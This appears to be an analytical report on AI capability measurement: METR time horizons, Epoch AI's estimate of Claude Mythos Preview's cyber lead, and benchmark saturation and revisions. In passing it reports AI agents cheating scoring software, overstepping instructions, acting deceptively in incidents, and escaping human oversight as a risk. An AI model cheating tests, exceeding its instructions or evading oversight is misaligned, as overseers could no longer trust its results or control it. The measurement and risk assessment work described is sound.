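The argument also depends on an upper limit on what models can do, which is hard to get from tests once models pass most of them. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not set an upper bound on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it also relied on other evidence, including some from Anthropic.

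METR was less comfortable by November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it had far more access to private data than for the October review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report. A chart should keep showing the old threshold, as with compute thresholds in law.

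### How far ahead of trend was Claude Mythos Preview?

A trend line can also show how unusual a new model is. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks, and that its release had not caused a catastrophe.

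Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) went through the public evidence that June. Epoch AI put about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks on one scale, using a modified version of its general capabilities index, and compared new models with the straight-line trend since early 2025. In effect:

months ahead = (model's score − score the trend predicts for that date) ÷ points the trend gains per month

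Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

Epoch AI could also explain the disagreement. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic released in April was much stronger. Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference until newer, harder tests came out.

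Epoch AI also had to estimate the maximum achievable score on ExploitGym, one of the new tests. The test has 898 real software flaws, but its developers estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack it requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, and found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

The seven months apply mostly to exploiting flaws that someone has already identified. For finding new ones, Epoch AI had no unsaturated benchmark, so it looked at how many flaws organizations were recording. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. As with incident counts, much of the rise may have come from people searching harder, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model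 found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

Whether a model is ahead of trend also depends on which trend you use. METR judged Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor, to be roughly on trend for its software and research tasks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* argues that Mythos was not a break in the trend once you allow for its greater size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had still crossed a threshold and become quite scary. I see no contradiction, because a model's position relative to the trend doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

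The most practical use of the seven-month figure is planning. A company that expected to have a year to prepare its defenses would have five months after a jump of that size. Epoch AI concluded that software makers would need to patch flaws much faster if these abilities became widely available. Their availability depends on Anthropic's decisions about access, which the graph does not show.

### Is a capability series the better early signal?

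Supporters of capability series can make a strong case that these series give the more objective early signal. Outsiders can run many of the tests themselves, and people who disagree sharply about AI risk can still agree on a score. Tests can also give a signal before any harm occurs, while an incident database can only record what has already gone wrong. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, a comparison AISI could make because it had tracked such abilities since 2023. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape or undermine human oversight.

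The best reply is that even with an objective measure of ability, someone still has to decide what level is dangerous and whether the safeguards are good enough once models reach it. The signal also isn't always that early. Epoch AI published its estimate two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it.

Critics argue that a capability trend line mostly provokes fear or excitement, because it doesn't identify anything unsafe that someone could fix. Investors can use the same METR chart as a reason to put more money into AI. The cyber trend has also drawn opposing reactions. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls it a national security risk requiring urgent action, while skeptics took the quiet release of GPT-5.5 as a reason to relax.

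The critics' best point may be about incentives. Developers have to build a more capable model to get a longer time horizon, whereas to score better on a test of how easily humans can monitor their models, they have to make the models easier to monitor (or cheat). Incidents also give people something definite to respond to. Cotra writes that after a wave of misalignment incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given to a subcommittee in September, was also about what AI agents had actually done.

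But it's hard to interpret a model's misbehavior without knowing what the model can do. A model that oversteps its instructions in a fifth of tests is a nuisance if it can barely use a web browser, and a serious danger if it can break into a hospital's network. The October review is also a problem for the critics, since METR's reviewers agreed that risk was low mainly because capability was limited. Without capability measurements, they would have had much less basis for any rating.

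METR now works on both. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered what the agents could do and, separately, whether they would attempt harmful actions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts the incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and by how deceptive it was. This chart comes much closer to measuring danger than a time horizon does, but it needs the companies' cooperation and a lot of judgment about each incident, so it will be difficult to repeat the same way for decades.

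Anyone who can afford only one long series should probably track capability, because that series is the most likely to stay comparable over time. The chart should then carry a dated note giving the current reason for thinking the risk is low. In October 2026 the note would have read "mainly because the models are not capable enough", and readers could have kept that in mind when judging the slope of the line.

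## Measuring how long a task an AI agent can finish

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in human working time, a unit people already understand. A score of 62% on a coding test means little to someone who hasn't seen the test, and nobody can compare it with 62% on a harder one. Working time puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale, which has no maximum. But METR estimates the horizon indirectly, by fitting a curve to results on tasks it chose and timed, and those choices affect the estimate.

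### From timed people to a fitted curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Some examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
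| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data to a new format, and write the script |
| 8 hours | Speed up a tool for testing trades on past data, aiming for 30 times faster |

To time the longer tasks, METR mostly used professionals with about five years of experience, who had the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. On most of these tasks, they earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary average.

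METR then ran each agent about eight times on each task (now six) and used software to mark every run as a success or a failure. Some tasks have a continuous score, such as how fast the finished program runs, and for these METR set the pass mark at roughly human performance, so an agent that gets most of the way there still fails. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring software.

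Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes humans time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

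Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, eight times each, with these invented results:

| Human time | Successes out of 8 | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 6 | 75% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 25% | 27% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 13% | 12% |

The best fit has h = 60 minutes and β = 1.01. To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8 and solve for t:

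t = h / 2^(1.386/β) ≈ 23 minutes

Both horizons come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so an agent's 80% horizon can fall when it solves a long task more often. If the same agent had solved the four-hour task three times instead of once, the fitted curve would be flatter, which would raise its 50% horizon to 77 minutes but lower its 80% horizon to 19 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, warned about this in a January 2026 note for METR and described the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought".

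METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates. For models from 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. The 80% horizons doubled every 213 days but were much shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

### What a two-hour horizon leaves out

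A two-hour task is one that would take a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they finish, according to METR, partly because they often write working code in one go. Other data measured in human time are just as easy to mistake for an agent's running time. Fortune (2026) wrote in September about OpenAI tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", although OpenAI's time bands are probably estimates of how long a person would need.

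The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average over tasks of similar length, and the agent's chance of success on each one can be much higher or lower. METR looked at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours for GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of the failures.

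METR's tasks also need very little background knowledge, unlike most office work. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using five real issues from METR's code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. So a two-hour horizon means work that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project might do it in 7 to 24 minutes.

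Time horizons can be very different outside software. In his note for METR, Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. He estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. In some domains, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether an AI will succeed, so a horizon means very little. METR found this for questions about videos, and a study of a broad range of economically useful tasks found the same.

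Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or involved coordinating in real time. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point lowered success by roughly 8%, after allowing for length. Agents improved about as quickly on the messier half as on the cleaner half, which suggests that messiness lowers success rates without slowing improvement. But even the messier tasks were quite tidy, and software scored all of them. METR later found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

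METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

How much to discount a horizon depends on the work, so no standard discount applies. Even software tasks shorter than an agent's horizon aren't necessarily safe to delegate. Some are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, and METR can't measure horizons at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken.

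### Too few long tasks, and too many guesses

The original task set had the fewest tasks at the lengths that mattered most for measuring 2025's best models. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out in December 2025 that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, so a model that happens to be good at three or four of them can place much higher on the chart.

METR's horizon estimates have wide error bars. Kwa gives a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals overlap heavily, but comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the overlap suggests, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimated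 horizon.

The human times are shaky too. People often failed the longer tasks. Only 286 of the 558 attempts in the original data succeeded, and METR ignored the failures when setting the times. Researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks. In the enlarged set of 228 tasks, 29% of the human times are expert estimates, and Cotra, who now works at METR, writes that estimates are more common for the long tasks. The long tasks matter most for the newest models.

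*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these problems could change the results. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by about as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

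As with training compute, an error of the same proportion at every task length leaves the slope unchanged, but an error that grows with task length would change it. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

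Agreement between METR's two public data releases doesn't settle the matter either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the releases are not independent replications, because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs.

### Equal ratios are not equal steps

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this in October with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They let the data choose the relationship:

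ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI has its own ability, α, but the function f, which converts human time into difficulty, is the same for all of them. If f is a straight line, the formula is METR's with one β shared by every AI.

The fitted f was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical half-hour task was barely harder for the AIs than a typical two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

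To check that the bend wasn't noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curves to four-fifths of the task families (groups of similar tasks) and predicted the results on the rest. The curves did better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two approaches give nearly the same results, so the finding changes how we should read the chart's history more than it changes the latest models' positions.

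They also found that repeated runs of the same task are correlated, so eight attempts at one task give much less information than single attempts at eight different tasks. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

Surprisingly, Nguyen and Fithian found that each AI's ability α, suitably rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may be an excellent chart of ability with slightly misleading axis labels. The exponential trend still holds, because release dates aren't used to fit the horizons. But nobody knows the shape of f beyond about 30 hours, where it could become steeper or flatten. If it flattens, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement in the models.

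### Real work at OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, has data on how agents do on jobs that researchers actually give them. Of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

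Three days later, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared data from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon with extrapolations of METR's chart. Naam extrapolated the horizons using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for matching models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

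Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. The essay concludes that the charts are badly misleading about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the real tasks might be impossible. Using the best available models instead of matching ones raises the gap from 33-fold to 133-fold. If Anthropic has the best models, some of the 133-fold gap is a gap between companies. The 33-fold figure is fairer, but it still comes from comparing real work with a horizon converted from ECI rather than one METR measured.

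Impossible tasks also limit how high an agent's success rate can go. If a fifth of the jobs that researchers delegate can't be done by anyone, perhaps because the data are missing, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time, and a very good but imperfect agent has no 80% horizon. Kwa similarly warns that if broken tasks in a benchmark cap every model's score at 98%, every model's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

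OpenAI's two bands are enough for a rough calculation. Put their midpoints at 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw METR's curve through the success rates:

| Horizon from OpenAI's two bands | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% success on possible tasks, if a fifth of all tasks are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

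The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes and has hardly grown since March. But the 50% horizon, calculated from the same data, doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original trend. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon also doubled about every six months. These estimates are crude because they extrapolate a curve from two points to much shorter tasks. Still, they show that slow growth at 80% success is weak evidence of slow progress.

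Impossible tasks don't explain most of the gap in level, though. In this example, allowing for them raises October's 80% horizon less than threefold, but the gap is 33-fold. A larger part may come from whose time the companies count. OpenAI's bands are based on estimated human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If that means the effort of a researcher who already knows the code, a 12-minute job at OpenAI could take METR's contractors between one and three and a half hours, based on the 5-to-18-fold difference METR found on its own code.

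OpenAI's figures also have a weakness as a trend, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a team gave agents only these two kinds of task, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 60%, its overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. The success rate can also rise as people learn which tasks are worth delegating.

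Naam is right that, in practice, a manager who sees a horizon of 26.7 hours and hands an agent three days of ordinary company work will usually be disappointed. But the claim that AI is improving much more slowly than the charts suggest needs better evidence, such as monthly success rates on a fixed mix of tasks, with the impossible ones removed.

### Using the number safely

The safest use of time horizons is to measure how fast agents are improving, over several years, at software tasks with clear success criteria. That rate is much more reliable than any single horizon, and it matters more for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues calculated when AI would reach a horizon of one working month, starting from a model with a horizon of 39 minutes. Halving every horizon would delay that date by about seven months, but it would slip by nearly five years if horizons took twice as long to double.

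Even so, a forecast should allow for growth speeding up or slowing down. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

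Time horizons can also show large differences between models. A tenfold difference outside the 2-to-30-minute range is almost certainly meaningful, but Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model's time horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the previous best.

Time-horizon measurements can't show how much faster a company's research will go. Doubling the horizon doesn't necessarily halve the human work, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways. To find out what agents can take over, a company needs to test them on tasks from its own work and record how long its staff take on the same tasks. It should keep some of those tasks unchanged and secret so that it can test next year's agents on them too.

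## Handling a test that models have outgrown

When models saturate a benchmark, researchers introduce a harder test. The same models score close to zero on it, and then scores start to rise again. A chart that always shows the current test therefore drops sharply each time the test changes. Anyone who sees only the scores on the newest test may think AI is as weak as it ever was.

### Six years apart, with the same score

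MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an exam on subjects from genetics to international law. Dan Hendrycks was its lead author in 2020, and in early 2025 he co-authored a much harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these scores:

| Date | Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MMLU | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
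| 2023 | MMLU | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| 2024 | MMLU | GPT-4o | 88.7% |
| 2025 | MMLU | GPT-4.1 | 90.2% |
| Early 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | o3-mini (high) | 13.4% |
| April 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 | 44.7% |

The first and last scores are less than a point apart, so a newspaper that reported only the best score on the leading general exam would have shown almost no progress over six years.

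Progress can look slower than it is when scores approach a test's maximum. MMLU scores rose 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only 3.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that makes no avoidable mistakes can't be expected to score much above 93%. Measured from a maximum of 93.5%, GPT-4 fell short by 7.1 points and GPT-4.1 by 3.3, which would mean the newer model made less than half as many avoidable mistakes. But Lee points out that differences this small could be random noise, so a saturated test can't show whether the newer model actually improved.

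New tests start with low scores partly because their makers choose questions that current models get wrong. Suppose a test maker has 1,000 questions, and today's best model answers 900 of them correctly. The test maker publishes only the other 100, so that model scores 0% on the new test. If next year's model answers the same 900 and 50 more, it scores 50% on the new test, though it would have gained only 5 points on the full set. Choosing questions this way makes AI look weaker than it is at first and makes its later progress look faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam as built to be hard for AI and reports that frontier models gained 30 points on it in a year. Some of that gain may come from the way its makers chose the questions.

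### Which tests the AI Index still needs

The AI Index reduces the sawtooth pattern by leaving old tests on its main chart when it adds new ones. The 2026 edition plots eleven benchmarks, each as a percentage of its human baseline, on an axis that goes back to 2012. But most of the lines now have little room left to rise. Models had already matched people on the long-running tests, such as ImageNet (recognizing images), SuperGLUE (understanding English) and MMLU. Since the 2025 edition, they have also reached or approached the human level on PhD-level science questions, competition mathematics and questions that combine text with images. Stanford HAI names only two tests on which models were still below the human level: SWE-bench Verified, where they were close, and OSWorld, a test of using a computer, where they were within 6 points.

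The tests with more room for scores to rise, such as Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, are not on that chart but appear later in the chapter. They may not have that room for long. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the ARC-AGI-2 test that the index featured in April.

A break in a series is also easy to miss when the old and new tests have similar names. In the index, the best OSWorld score rises from roughly 12% to 66.3%. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. A reader who overlooks the "2.0" will see a gain of about 6 points, but the scores come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

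Before deciding that models have outgrown a test, its maintainers need to know how many of its questions are faulty, and published figures need checking. The 2026 index gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K figure is hard to believe, because GPT-4 scored 92% on that test in 2023. The index's chart labels the axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a detection method ranks as most likely to be faulty. If that is the meaning here, the 42% applies only to those 50 questions, and most of GSM8K could be sound.

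### METR's January 2026 revision

A time horizon should avoid the sawtooth, because hours have no maximum. GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take three hours. Lee notes that this is a factor of 5,400, far more than any percentage score could show. But METR can measure horizons only if it has tasks too long for the best models to complete, and by the end of 2025 it was running out of them.

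To make *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, updated 53 of the rest and added 73, for a total of 228. Most of the removed or updated tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them, compared with 6 before.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer available to the public. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed big changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and some models had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR tested two others, an early GPT-4 and o1-preview, on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew them. Here are seven of the re-estimated models, with horizons in minutes:

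| Model | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

In the old version, the second GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the first. In the new one, the two horizons are nearly equal, so eight months of apparent progress in 2023 disappeared without any change in either model. Both horizons are in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans hardly affects its difficulty. In that range, a small change in measured ability changes the horizon a lot, which probably explains why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much.

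METR was also switching from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It sensibly checked the two changes separately. For three models it has horizons, in minutes, for every combination:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, old software | 9.2 | 56 | 94 |
| Old tasks, new software | 6.0 | 59 | 78 |
| New tasks, old software | 6 | 56 | 116 |
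| New tasks, new software | 5 | 57 | 119 |

The new software cut o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. The new tasks raised it with either software. METR concluded that most of the revision came from the tasks and from random variation between runs, and relatively little from the software. If METR had tested only the old tasks with the old software and the new tasks with the new software, it could not have told these causes apart.

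### How the revision changed the forecast

Lowering the estimates for early models and raising them for later ones makes the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. That is about 20% shorter, which means 26% more doublings per year. METR describes progress as 20% more rapid, but that figure is the reduction in doubling time, not the increase in pace.

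The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused the old ones. The three earliest points, which strongly influence the slope, are therefore identical in both versions. Splicing usually means using models measured both ways to convert the old values to the new scale, which METR didn't do. It's not obvious how it could have, since GPT-4's estimate fell by about half while GPT-5's rose by about half, and no single conversion factor fits both.

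To see how much this matters, extend the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 by a year:

horizon after one year = present horizon × 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

| Trend used | Old version, from 289 minutes | New version, from 320 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 18 hours (doubling in 196 days) | 19 hours (196 days) |
| Since 2023 | 22 hours (165 days) | 37 hours (131 days) |
| Since 2024 | 49 hours (109 days) | 93 hours (89 days) |

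METR's change of tasks would have nearly doubled a forecast based on the trend since 2024. The choice of starting year matters even more, since with the new version of the tasks it can vary the forecast from about half a working week to more than two working weeks.

The new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old one's confidence interval, but this is weaker evidence that the two agree than it seems. METR explains that the interval allows for drawing a completely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set were also in the old one. The change in doubling time is also larger than any ErnestScribbler got by reanalyzing the human times.

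METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty than the old ones, as a natural result of choosing them without a rigid rule. It considers the better tasks worth a slight change in what the series measures, which seems right because the old set could barely measure the newest models. But METR could have had both the better tasks and a clearer comparison if it had written down a selection rule first.

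### Three weeks later

The larger task set made the estimates more precise. With the revision, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 22 days after the revision. Aigazine gives the first published result as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 hours to nearly 98, which put the upper limit at almost seven times the estimate.

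Saturation makes MMLU scores bunch together near the top, but on METR's time-horizon chart it makes the error bars shoot upward. Without enough tasks that the model fails, METR can't tell where the model's ability ends. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's curve, which it explained in a note later that month (METR, 2026). The software had been penalizing steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks, so a curve that is too shallow falls to 50% at too long a task length and overstates the model's horizon. Fixing this cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The mistake had tended to shorten weak models' horizons, so it exaggerated the growth from weak to strong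 models. METR calculated the doubling times of 131 and 89 days before the fix, so they are probably a little too short.

The same note shows how far other reasonable choices can move Opus 4.6:

| Calculation | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published in February | about 14.5 hours (interval 6 to 98) |
| After the March correction | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| With every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
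| With private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The third row looks absurd, since better results give a shorter 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve had to be shallow to allow for that. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and falls to 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

The fall in the last row comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found the high scores legitimate and suspects that the fall results from a few tasks carrying so much weight.

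Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also matter more when models are close to the test's upper limit. METR found that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks rated longest are rated that way partly because someone overestimated their length, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long. One rough correction would shorten those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

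Most of the alternatives in the note lower the recent 50% horizons. The interval of 5 to 66 hours gives the opposite impression because it extends much further above 12 hours than below. For Opus 4.6 in March, "somewhere around 7 to 12 hours, on these tasks" would have been a better estimate to quote than the midpoint of the interval.

### A third set of tasks

On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That is roughly half the length of the test's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. The METR page also listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR attributes such gaps mainly to limited capacity, but they still leave the record with few measurements of the newest models.

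Before Claude Opus 5.5's release in September, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing the model on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a well-known AI research competition and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. This may be a good way to judge whether one model could dramatically speed up AI research, but the results can't extend a trend line that starts in 2019.

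On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next version of the chart, using results from a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is slightly above the 37 hours projected from the trend since 2023 and about twice the 19 hours projected from the trend since 2019. The tasks had changed again, so this isn't a clean test of either forecast.

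The new doubling time of about 110 days doesn't show that progress has slowed, even though January's version gave 89 days for the trend since 2024. The old tasks gave 109 days for the same period, so changing the tasks has already shifted METR's estimate by 20 days.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, partly because timing people is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, by Lee's calculation. Three attempts at each of 20 such tasks would cost $480,000, even if nobody failed. METR would also have to find experienced programmers who could spend a month on one task. Estimates are the practical choice, but if they are still wrong by up to a factor of four, the error could be as large as two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the new rate.

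METR has started using verbal grades for some of the open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" at designing new AI evaluations a year ago, and that Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". These grades are too coarse to give a doubling time, but they show a change that a score of zero useful designs would have hidden.

### What to do when a test runs out

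METR did several of these things in January, and its difficulties suggest the rest.

1. Overlap the old and new tests. Start while the best models still fail a good part of the old test, and run both on models from across the whole range of ability. Write down the rule for choosing new tasks before seeing any results. If the testing software has to change as well, test that change separately. Nguyen and Fithian also recommend publishing diagnostic plots when a suite grows to include longer tasks, to check that human time still tracks difficulty for AI.

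2. Rerun old models before their developers withdraw them, and keep the full transcripts and settings. Include some models with downloadable weights. A company can shut off access to its own model at any time, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run an open one again in ten years.

3. Publish both versions. The METR page offers versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side, with the raw data, the analysis code and a dated list of changes. Growth rates from the two versions should also cover the same models. METR's 165 and 131 days came from overlapping but different sets, so part of the difference may have nothing to do with the tasks.

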